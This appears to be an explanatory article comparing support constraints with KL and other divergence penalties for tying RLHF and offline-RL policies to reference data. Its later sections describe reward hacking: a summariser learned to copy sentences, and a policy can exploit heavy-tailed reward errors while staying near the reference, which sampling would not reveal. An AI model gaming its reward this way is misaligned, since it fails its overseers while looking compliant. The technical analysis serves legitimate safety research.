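# Support constraints versus density penalties for keeping an optimiser close to data

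## What does it mean to tie an optimiser to data?

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. In machine learning, the measure usually stands in for a goal that is harder to write down, and a strong enough search tends to find outputs that score well but don't meet that goal. A common safeguard is to keep the search close to data that people already trust, such as human-written text, the actions of a working controller, or designs that have been built. The two main ways to do this are density penalties and support constraints. A *density penalty* lowers the optimiser's score when it changes how often things happen, compared with the data. A *support constraint* lets it change those frequencies by any amount but rules out anything that doesn't appear in the data. The two rules permit different behaviour, so they protect against different mistakes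 in the measure.

An early OpenAI experiment illustrates the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. No formula measures that tone, so the team showed human labellers four continuations at a time and asked which was best. The team fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices, and then trained GPT-2 to raise the reward model's score. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases.

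That reward model had learned only from GPT-2's own continuations, so its score was meaningful on similar text but was an extrapolation on text unlike anything GPT-2 writes. A model trained to maximise that score without limit ends up producing incoherent strings. The team therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the retrained model's probabilities moved away from the original's.

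The *policy*, written π, is the distribution over outputs that the optimiser produces, here the retrained GPT-2. The *reference distribution*, π0, is the one the policy stays tied to, here the original GPT-2. The optimiser raises the *proxy reward* U, while people want the *true utility* V. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the difference as an *error* X, so that U = V + X. Training uses only U, so an output can get the same reward from a high X as from a high V. The *density ratio* π(x)/π0(x) is how many times more likely an outcome x is under the policy than under the reference. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability.

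### Two outcomes

Suppose a summarising program can only paraphrase an article or copy a sentence from it. The reference policy paraphrases 90% of the time and copies 10% of the time. A policy that copies half the time has a density ratio of 5 for copying and about 0.56 for paraphrasing. A support constraint allows this policy, because the reference does both things. It also allows a policy that always copies. A density penalty penalises both policies, and penalises the one that always copies more heavily.

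If the reference instead never copies, a support constraint rules out even one copied sentence in a million. The most common density penalty does too, because it becomes infinite if the policy ever copies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that a policy with a finite penalty of this kind cannot give positive probability to anything the reference gives zero probability. The usual density penalty therefore includes a support constraint and also penalises departures from the reference within the support.

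Learned models rarely assign an action a probability of exactly zero, so practitioners use a threshold to define support. In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) define the support in a given situation as the actions whose probability under the reference exceeds some small number. They define a density constraint as an upper limit on a *divergence*, a number that is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

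### Ways to measure the departure

The divergence most in use is *reverse KL*, after Kullback and Leibler:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/π0(x)]

It is the average log density ratio over the things that the policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Forward KL* exchanges the roles:

KL(π0‖π) = Σ π0(x) log [π0(x)/π(x)]

This measure averages over what the reference does, so it grows mainly when the policy stops doing something the reference does often.

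Both belong to a larger family, the *f-divergences*. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio, and average the result under the reference:

D_f(π‖π0) = Σ π0(x) f(π(x)/π0(x))

The function f sets the penalty for each value of the density ratio r. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the common choices: r log r gives reverse KL, −log r gives forward KL, and (r − 1)² gives the *chi-squared divergence*. Since r averages 1 under the reference, the chi-squared divergence is the variance of r. For an outcome that the policy makes a hundred times more likely than the reference does, f is about 461 under reverse KL and 9,801 under chi-squared.

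Chi-squared is also related to *coverage*, which is how well samples from the reference represent what a policy does. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the density ratio averaged under the policy, which equals one plus chi-squared. (The paper defines chi-squared with a factor of one half, so in its notation the average is one plus twice the divergence.) A high value means that the policy often acts where the reference supplied few examples, so a reward fitted to those examples was fitted to little data there.

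*Rényi divergences* form another family, with a dial called the order, α:

D_α(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π0(x) [π(x)/π0(x)]^α

Raising the order gives the largest density ratios more weight. In the limit at order 1 the formula becomes reverse KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + chi-squared), and as the order goes to infinity it becomes the log of the single largest density ratio. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that for any fixed pair of distributions the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. The summarising program gives these values:

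| Measure | Policy copies half the time | Policy always copies |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.37 | infinite |
| Reverse KL (Rényi, order 1) | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| Rényi, order ∞ | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 9.00 |
| Support constraint | satisfied | satisfied |

The Rényi values in the last column are the same for every order because a policy that always copies is the reference restricted to one kind of outcome.

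Because of the ordering, a limit at a high order also applies to every lower one. For example, a cap on the largest density ratio also bounds reverse KL. A limit at a low order need not bound the higher ones. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million under the reference and a policy produces it one time in a hundred, the density ratio is 10,000 and chi-squared is about 100, but reverse KL is only 0.08 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës give a more extreme example, in which reverse KL is finite but the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

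A support constraint can also be expressed using a divergence from this family. The divergence of order 0 with its arguments exchanged, D₀(π0‖π), is minus the log of the probability that the policy gives to the reference's support. It is zero exactly when the policy never leaves that support. A support constraint therefore requires this divergence to be zero, and the divergence does not depend on relative frequencies inside the support.

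### A price or a budget

Whichever divergence D an engineer picks, there are two ways to impose it. The penalised form maximises

E_π[U] − β D(π‖π0)

where E_π[U] is the policy's average proxy reward and β is a positive constant. The budgeted form maximises E_π[U] subject to D(π‖π0) ≤ ε.

*From Approximation to Emergence* says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and for reverse KL this description is exact. Let R(ε) be the highest average reward available within ε nats of the reference. R rises with ε, but each further nat adds less than the one before. If the penalty subtracts β units of reward per nat, the optimiser keeps moving until the next nat would add less than β. The slope of R equals β at that point, and the resulting policy is also the best one available within that number of nats. Suppose that the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation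 1 under the reference. Then R(ε) rises from its starting point by √(2ε), and the optimiser moves 1/(2β²) nats. At β = ½ it moves 2 nats and gains 2 units of reward, and at β = ¼ it moves 8 nats and gains 4.

The penalty and the constraint are equivalent only when their values are matched, and in practice the matching values are not known. A fixed β sets the trade-off between reward and divergence but not the divergence itself, so the same β has a different effect if the reward's scale doubles. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward for this reason, and still found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they turned the penalty into a constraint by setting a target divergence, 10 nats for happy text and 6 for vividly descriptive text. A controller changed β by at most 2% a step, raising it when the divergence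 was above target and lowering it when the divergence was below. A penalty also sets no upper limit on divergence, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on any finite divergence. A constraint does set a limit, though only on the quantity that D measures, and when errors are heavy-tailed (when extreme values are not rare enough) a small reverse KL still allows a great deal of error.

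The right KL budget depends on how much data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve and the proxy is learned from M pairwise comparisons. They proved that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget. On that rule, the budget should grow like log M, which adds only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

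### Where the two rules are in use

The GPT-2 experiment was an early instance of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), now a standard way to finish training a language model. Developers first train the model on example answers to produce the reference. They then fit a reward model to human comparisons of its outputs, and adjust the policy to raise that reward minus β times reverse KL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method, which applies the reward at the end of a response and a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word), equal to β times the log of the token's density ratio. The policy may still suffer from *overoptimisation*, a fall in true utility while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place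 of human judgement and training smaller proxies on its labels. As the policy moved away from the reference, the gold score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

Developers have since split over whether to keep the penalty. Some drop it to let the policy move further when a program can check the answer, as in much mathematics and coding. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better results without it, whereas *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also cites evidence that a carefully designed KL term improves both reasoning and stability. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often ends in meaningless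 text. The split makes some sense if the penalty mainly limits the effect of reward errors, since a sound checker makes fewer of them than a learned reward.

Most work on the support constraint has been in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the learner gets a fixed record of situations, actions and results, perhaps from a robot or a fleet of vehicles, and must find a better policy without trying anything new. The reference is the policy that produced the record, which researchers call the behaviour policy. The learner estimates the long-run value of each action and prefers the action with the highest estimate. For actions missing from the record, the estimates are extrapolations. Some are far too high, and picking the maximum selects these overestimates. Mao and colleagues describe the trade-off between density and support constraints as remedies. A density constraint is simple to apply,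 but it holds the learner near the average quality of the recorded behaviour, even when the record contains some excellent actions. A support constraint leaves the learner free to choose those actions, but it needs an accurate model of what the behaviour policy might have done.

### Three faults in a reward

"Reward error" covers at least three different faults, and a tie to data does not treat them alike.

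**The proxy reward is accurate on the kind of thing the reference produces and unreliable elsewhere.** *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down once an optimiser maximises speed alone. If the reward is sound throughout the support, a support constraint is enough in principle, and penalising changes in frequency as well only reduces performance.

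**The reward is wrong inside the data.** In this case, the reference model already produces the overrated outcome occasionally. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned to summarisation. Their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are easy to verify. The original GPT-2 copied some of the time. After training on 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. Training used a KL penalty throughout. A support constraint could not have helped, because copying was within the support. A density penalty can at least limit how much more common such an outcome becomes, if the penalty is strong enough, but it also holds back rare outcomes that are good.

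The reward may be right about everything it measures and still omit something people want. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure. In U = V + X, the omission is part of X, but more data on the measured items would never reveal it. The reference policy may meet the requirement even though the reward omits it. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately relied on this when they asked labellers to judge only style and used the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Staying close to the reference can preserve a requirement only as far as the reference meets it. If one recorded driver in ten breaks the speed limit, speeding is inside the support, and a policy that always speeds satisfies a support constraint.

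## What do forward and reverse KL each forbid?

Under a reverse KL penalty, the policy can never do something that the reference never does. A forward KL penalty allows this, but the policy can't completely stop doing anything that the reference does. Both limits follow from the formula for the best policy under each penalty.

### The best policy under each penalty

With reverse KL, the optimiser chooses probabilities π(x) that sum to 1 and maximise

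Σ π(x) U(x) − β Σ π(x) log [π(x)/π0(x)]

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that stands for the value of one more unit of probability. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so the derivative must equal λ for every outcome the policy uses:

U(x) − β log [π(x)/π0(x)] − β = λ

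Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π0(x) exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference with each probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. If π0(x) is zero, the product is zero whatever the reward.

The same steps work for forward KL. The objective is now

Σ π(x) U(x) − β Σ π0(x) log [π0(x)/π(x)]

and setting the derivative equal to λ gives

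U(x) + β π0(x)/π(x) = λ

π(x) = β π0(x) / (λ − U(x))

Here λ can't be lower than the highest reward of any outcome, including outcomes that the reference never produces. If some outcome had a reward above λ, moving probability to it would improve the objective. The formula covers only outcomes in the reference's support. When their probabilities add up to less than 1 even at the lowest permitted λ, the remainder goes to the highest-reward outcome outside the support. The penalty has no term for that outcome, because forward KL averages over outcomes drawn from the reference. Giving it probability raises the penalty only indirectly, by taking probability away from other outcomes.

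### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 5. The reference produces A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time and C never, and β is 1.

Under reverse KL, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.9 for A, 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 for B and 0 for C. The policy therefore produces A about 77% of the time, B about 23% and C never.

Under forward KL, λ must be at least 5. At λ = 5, A gets 0.9/5 = 18% and B gets 0.1/4 = 2.5%. A higher λ would shrink both shares, so λ stays at 5 and C gets the remaining 79.5%. If the reward of 5 is a reward model's extrapolation to an output absent from its training data, a forward KL penalty does almost nothing to stop the optimiser from exploiting it.

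Now suppose that the reference produces C one time in a million, and that C's reward is 20. Reverse KL gives C a weight of 0.000001 × e²⁰ ≈ 485, compared with about 1.17 for A and B together, so the policy produces C 99.8% of the time. Forward KL gives C about 95%. Changing C's reward and its reference probability separately shows which of them matters under each penalty:

| Probability of C under the reference | Reward for C | C under reverse KL | C under forward KL |
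|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 79.5% |
| 0.000001 | 5 | 0.01% | 79.5% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 95.0% |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 99.8% | 95.0% |

Whether C is very rare or absent in the reference makes almost no difference under forward KL, but it can make a large difference under reverse KL. Reverse KL is a support constraint only where the reference probability is exactly zero. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so reverse KL to a language model does not act as a support constraint.

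Reverse KL imposes a finite penalty on outcomes whose reference probability is small but positive. A policy that always produces an outcome of reference probability p incurs a penalty of β log(1/p), which is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million outcome. In the example, C becomes more likely than A and B combined once its reward passes about 14. Making C a thousand times rarer would raise that threshold by only 6.9. An outcome too rare to appear in testing can therefore become the policy's most likely outcome if its reward is wrong by a moderate amount.

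Forward KL instead limits how far the policy can reduce an outcome's probability relative to the reference. The multiplier λ is never more than β above the highest reward, so an outcome whose reward is g below the highest keeps at least β/(β + g) of its reference probability. In the last row of the table, A falls from 90% to 4.5% under forward KL and to 0.2% under reverse KL. If C's reward were 40 instead of 20, A's probability would be 2.25% under forward KL and about four in a trillion under reverse KL.

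The difference is clearest when β is close to zero. The reverse KL policy then puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward outcome that the reference ever produces, as does the best policy under a support constraint. The forward KL policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward outcome overall, whether or not the reference ever produces it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning from preferences, points out that more preference data would normally justify a weaker penalty, but that the reverse KL policy becomes deterministic as β approaches zero, which is undesirable in a language model.

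### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Many papers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering", where a mode is a peak of a distribution. The labels come from a different problem, fitting a limited model to a fixed target. Suppose the target has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −5 and +5, each with standard deviation 1, and the model is a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL, KL(model‖target), puts the model over one peak and leaves the other uncovered, because this divergence heavily penalises any probability the model places in the gap. Minimising forward KL, KL(target‖model), gives a curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 5.1. It covers both peaks but is highest in the middle of the gap, where the target has almost no probability.

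The trade-off in the bell curve example arises because a single bell curve can't match the target. A language model in RLHF starts as a copy of the reference, so it can match the reference perfectly. With no reward, both penalties therefore have the same best policy, π = π0. Once there is a reward, both labels can mislead. Suppose the reference solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by geometry 40% of the time, and both solutions earn the same reward. Each formula multiplies the two probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 60 to 40 for any β. Reverse KL keeps both modes here, but it lets a mode shrink quickly when its reward is lower, and how quickly depends on β.

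A mode-covering policy is not necessarily cautious. In the example, the forward KL policy covered the reference's modes with 20.5% of its time and spent the other 79.5% on something the reference never did.

The labels better describe how a network approximates the best policy. The reverse KL optimum is π* = π0 exp(U/β)/Z. For any policy π, the average reward minus β KL(π‖π0) equals a constant minus β KL(π‖π*). Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as fitting π to π* by reverse KL, and a network that can't represent π* may settle on only some of the peaks of π*.

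Other methods fit the policy to the optimum with the KL in the opposite direction. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) define their target π* with reverse KL penalties towards the reference, then train the network towards that target by minimising the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

### What a paper or a program means by "reverse"

Authors use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. He et al. call the two KL(π‖·) penalties in their objective "forward KL", but call the same form "reverse KL" in an appendix. The order of the arguments in the formula is a safer guide than the name.

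Even the formula may not describe what the training code does. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, so programs usually estimate the KL at each position from the one token that the policy sampled. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training on problems with checkable answers, samples several answers to each question and scores each one against the group. It estimates KL with a formula known as k3:

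w − 1 − log w, where w = π0/π for the sampled token

k3 equals reverse KL when averaged over the policy's samples, but the program differentiates the formula with the sampled token held fixed, which gives (1 − w) times the gradient of log π. The term with the 1 averages to zero over samples. In the other term, the weight w = π0/π turns the average under the policy into an average under the reference, which gives the gradient of forward KL.

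*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points this out, as several earlier papers had. A GRPO run can therefore plot reverse KL while its updates reduce forward KL. The paper also gives a small correction that restores the reverse KL gradient.

The two formulas for the best policy apply to whole responses, but GRPO usually penalises each token separately. Separate penalties ignore the fact that an early token can lead the model into text that the reference would rarely write. Yao and colleagues add the missing terms, so that each token's penalty includes the divergence of the tokens after it. With the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this raised pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 22.0% to 45.2% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, the ordinary penalty did better on that test, by 50.9% to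 42.2%.

Zhang and Ba recommend the separate penalty when responses are long and rewards are reliable. In their search-engine tasks, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty averaged 10.6%, while ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. The methods also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the penalty.

### Experiments that compare the two directions

Four papers compare forward and reverse KL in language-model training and report conflicting results, partly because they tie the policy to different things.

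The usual reference is a frozen copy of the original model. Yao and colleagues tested this setup by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems. With the k3 estimator, reverse KL had a higher pass@16 than forward KL on five of six test sets, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and the 2024 AIME (32.2% against 22.3%). Forward KL was higher on the sixth, the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%).

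They then repeated the runs after subtracting an average value from the penalty, because k3 is never negative and so always pushes in one direction. Forward KL now led on MATH500, by 75.2% to 68.3%, and reverse KL led on the 2025 AIME, by 19.9% to 10.5%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a gap of seven points is about two problems. The results favour reverse KL overall, but changing the estimator reversed the order on individual tests. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the model's choices more random than is useful in mathematics.

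He et al. penalise divergence from the original model, and also from the policy of the previous step to keep each update small. They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful replies, and a larger model scored the results out of ten. With reverse KL in both penalties, the average score was 9.52, compared with 9.07 for the standard algorithm, PPO.

To compare the two directions, they switched only the penalty towards the current policy to forward KL. Over three runs, training became steadier but ended at a lower reward. They kept reverse KL for the penalty towards the original model, so the experiment gives little evidence about which direction is better for keeping a policy close to data. Forward and reverse KL are also nearly equal when two policies are very close, so the difference in results may come from large updates or noisy estimates.

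Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the policy as the KL reference. They computed KL exactly on the 32 most likely tokens and estimated the rest. The model averaged 42.3% over seven question sets with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL.

The gap came almost entirely from questions that need several facts in sequence. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, forward KL scored 45.8% and reverse KL 36.0%, while on three sets of simpler questions the two were within one point of each other. When Zhang and Ba added a term that moves some probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, reverse KL's score rose to 42.5% and forward KL's hardly changed. This suggests that forward KL helped by keeping the model's choices varied, which the added term can also do.

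**A filtered copy of the policy itself.** In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to preserve words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning and which GRPO training tends to eliminate. At each position, they take the policy's own distribution, remove tokens less than 2% as likely as the top one, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. The penalty for diverging from this filtered distribution applies only when the sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch, survives the filter, and belongs to an answer that scored below its group's average.

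With Qwen3-14B-Base, forward KL clearly outperformed reverse KL in this role. The full method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 57.5% for the best alternative. The team attributes this to forward KL rising steeply as a protected token's probability approaches zero, whereas reverse KL makes the policy imitate the filtered copy closely. The formulas suggest a sharper difference, because the filter sets the probability of removed tokens to exactly zero, which makes KL(π‖filtered copy) infinite whenever the policy could still produce one. Reverse KL then acts as a support constraint that forbids every removed token, which is much stricter than the team needed.

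Noise in the estimates may explain some of the disagreement between Zhang and Ba's result and that of Yao and colleagues. Forward KL averages over the reference, but these programs sample from the policy. A token whose probability the policy has cut to almost zero contributes heavily to forward KL but almost never appears in the samples. Zhang and Ba avoid most of that problem by computing the KL over the reference's 32 most likely tokens.

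Comparing forward and reverse KL at a single β mixes the effect of the direction with the effect of the penalty's strength. If the example above had only outcomes A and B, then at β = 1 reverse KL would raise B from 10% to 23%, and forward KL would raise it to 32%.

All the references in these experiments except the filtered copy give some probability to every token. The results mostly concern how much variety each penalty preserves. They provide little evidence about outputs that the reference essentially never produces, where the two formulas differ most.

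### A supervised loss is a forward KL penalty

Some training methods include a forward KL penalty without calling it one. Forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(π0‖π) = Σ π0(x) log π0(x) − Σ π0(x) log π(x)

The first sum doesn't depend on the policy. The rest, including the minus sign, is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to samples from the reference. This is the loss used in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a language model on example answers. Adding this loss on reference samples therefore has the same effect on training as adding forward KL with the same weight. If the examples come from human writers instead, the loss ties the policy to the distribution of their writing. Either way, it discourages the policy from abandoning what the examples contain but does little to stop it from producing anything else.

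This matters for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the reverse KL formula into

U(x) = β log [π(x)/π0(x)] + β log Z

so that any policy implies a reward. In the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. DPO then adjusts the policy until its implied rewards explain the recorded choices.

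Although DPO starts from a reverse KL penalty, its training loss is computed only on responses in the comparisons. *Beyond RLHF* notes that a DPO policy can therefore give probability to responses that the reference would never produce. In 2024 three research groups proposed adding an SFT term to prevent overoptimisation, a combination known as DPO+SFT.

The case for DPO+SFT rests on pessimism. Many reward functions may fit the same comparisons, so a cautious learner would choose the policy that does best when judged by whichever of them is least favourable to it. That policy is hard to compute for a language model. The proposals instead find the least favourable reward function first and then the best policy for it, which is easier and reduces to DPO+SFT. The two orders are sure to give the same answer if the set of candidate reward functions is *convex* (it contains every weighted average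 of its members), but the reward functions that a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the paper in which Huang and colleagues relate coverage to chi-squared, gives a counterexample with only two candidate reward functions. There are two equally common prompts and four possible responses, a0 to a3, and the learner has n comparisons. On the second prompt, the reference and the two candidates are as follows:

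| Response | Probability under the reference | True reward | Reward under the false candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | the rest | 0 | 0 |

However large n is, there is at least a 6% chance that neither a1 nor a2 appears in any comparison. Both candidates then fit the data equally well. The SFT term can't distinguish the candidates either, because a1 and a2 are equally likely under the reference. Training may therefore select the policy for the false candidate, which favours the worthless a2.

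A stronger reverse KL penalty doesn't fully solve the problem. In the false candidate's policy, a2 has weight exp(1/β)/(2n) and a0 has weight exp(1/(2β))/2, so a2 is more likely than a0 whenever β is below 1/(2 log n), which is about 0.07 for a thousand comparisons. Below that threshold, the policy's average true reward is at least 1/16 lower than that of a policy that always answers a0. The data cover the always-a0 policy well, since its density ratio never exceeds 2.

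Above the threshold, the shortfall comes from the first prompt, where a0 is slightly better than everything else and the penalty stops the policy from choosing it often enough. This shortfall is at least a constant divided by log n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound requires squaring n. These bounds hold for any weight on the SFT term. On the same problem, the shortfall of a method based on the chi-squared divergence shrinks like 1/√n.

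Adding the average of the two reward functions to the candidates shows why convexity matters. Under the average, a0, a1 and a2 all have reward 1/2, so the reward does not push the resulting policy towards a2. That policy is also closer to the reference in forward KL than the other two policies, so the SFT term breaks the tie in its favour. When β is small and n is large, it answers a0 nearly every time.

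The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for DPO+SFT, but it doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. The proof assumes that training resolves the tie in the worst way, and it uses a construction in which the decisive responses become rarer as the dataset grows. The original pessimistic policy, with the two steps in their proper order, keeps its guarantee even when the set of reward functions isn't convex.

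## Why does a KL penalty fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

An outcome that the policy produces only occasionally adds little to the reverse KL, even if the reference produces it far less often. If the rarest outcomes have large enough rewards, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while its KL from the reference shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved this in 2024 and named it *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

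The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, although the exponential is a borderline case.

### Moving a little probability to extreme rewards

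Let T(t) be the probability that the reward exceeds t under the reference, and shift the reward so that its average is zero. Choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c. Build a new distribution that gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t instead of T(t), and scale down the probabilities of all other rewards so that the total is still 1. The relative probabilities on each side of the threshold stay the same.

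This moves c/t − T(t) of probability across the threshold. Rewards above t average more than t, and rewards below t average less than zero, so the mean rises by more than

t × [c/t − T(t)] = c − t T(t)

For any distribution with a finite mean, t T(t) goes to zero as t grows. The mean therefore rises by at least about c.

The density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, so the KL is easy to write down:

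KL = (1 − c/t) log [(1 − c/t)/(1 − T(t))] + (c/t) log [(c/t)/T(t)]

The first term goes to zero as t grows. The second is at most (c/t) log [1/T(t)]. With a heavy tail, log [1/T(t)] is eventually smaller than a·t for any positive a, so the second term is eventually smaller than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL goes to zero. The constant c was also arbitrary, so for any target mean and any KL budget above zero, some distribution reaches the target within the budget.

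Suppose the reward follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. Rewards above t then average 1.5t. Moving 0.001 of the probability to rewards above 10,000 raises the mean by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving 0.0001 to rewards above 1,000,000 instead raises the mean by about 150 and produces a KL divergence of 0.003 nats, which is ten times the increase for less than a sixth of the divergence.

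The next table gives the KL divergence that the same move produces for four distributions. In every case, c is 10 and the mean rises by 10 to 15.

| Probability that the reward exceeds t | Moving 0.01 beyond 1,000 | Moving 0.0001 beyond 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (Pareto) | 0.15 nats | 0.002 nats |
| e^(−√t) (Weibull) | 0.26 nats | 0.03 nats |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Standard normal | about 5,000 nats | about 500,000 nats |

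The exponential distribution is the boundary case because log [1/T(t)] is then exactly t, which cancels the t in c/t. With thinner tails, the KL divergence needed for the same gain rises as t increases, and with thicker tails it falls.

The penalised objective has a best policy, π0 exp(U/β)/Z, only if Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy π0, is finite. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so no best policy exists however strong the penalty is. In the Pareto example with β = 1,000, moving 0.001 of probability to rewards above 10,000 adds 15 to the average reward but incurs a penalty of 20, so the objective falls. Moving 0.0001 to rewards above a million adds 150 and incurs a penalty of only 3.

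### From rewards to text, and from reward to utility

The construction so far reweights a distribution of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to tasks where each action has a fixed effect and the reward depends only on the final state. RLHF is such a task, since choosing a token appends it to the text and the reward model scores the finished response.

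The policy multiplies the probability of every response with a reward above t by one factor, and that of every other response by another. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the new and original distributions of responses equals the KL between their distributions of rewards. The model can produce the new distribution by picking each token with its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The KLs at each token add up to the KL for the whole response. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose results depend partly on chance events, such as changes in market prices, because such an agent can't reweight its outcomes freely.

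What happens to the true utility V? If V is light-tailed, a small KL keeps its average close to the reference's level. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof for the normal case. For any function f, the policy's average of f is at most the KL plus the log of the reference's average of e^f. Take f to be s(V − μ), where V is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and s is any positive number. With a KL of K nats, the rise in V is then at most K/s + sσ²/2, and the best choice of s gives

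rise in V ≤ σ√(2K)

Suppose that the error X follows the Pareto distribution above and that V has a standard deviation of 1. The policy that has a KL divergence of 0.003 nats from the reference raises the proxy reward by about 150, but it can raise the true utility by at most 0.08. Applying the same argument to −V shows that it can lower the utility by at most 0.08 too. The policy is therefore about as good as the reference, despite its much higher proxy reward. It also behaves like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, so someone reading a sample of its outputs would struggle to tell the two apart. All of this holds whether or not X and V are independent.

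True utility may be heavy-tailed too, as profits are in finance. A small KL then restricts neither the utility V nor the error X, and average utility could rise, fall or stay the same. If V and X were independent and the optimiser simply selected outcomes with a high V + X, whichever had the heavier tail would account for nearly all of the gain. There is some reason to expect the error to have the heavier tail, since measures often stop tracking their goal under optimisation pressure and reward hacking often produces very high scores. But independence is unrealistic, and without it average utility depends mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are, which a KL penalty does nothing to improve.

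### Why light-tailed, independent errors do less harm

Because exp(U/β) equals exp(X/β) × exp(V/β), if X and V are independent under the reference, the best policy multiplies the reference's distribution of V by exp(V/β) and rescales it, as it would if there were no error. Lowering β raises the average of V, because the slope of that average with respect to 1/β is the variance of V under the policy. As β approaches zero, the average approaches the highest possible utility, or grows without limit if utility is unbounded.

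The error still wastes some of the KL. If V and X are normal, each with a variance of 1, then at β = ½ the policy raises both by 2 units and uses 4 nats. Without the error, the same gain in utility would take only 2 nats.

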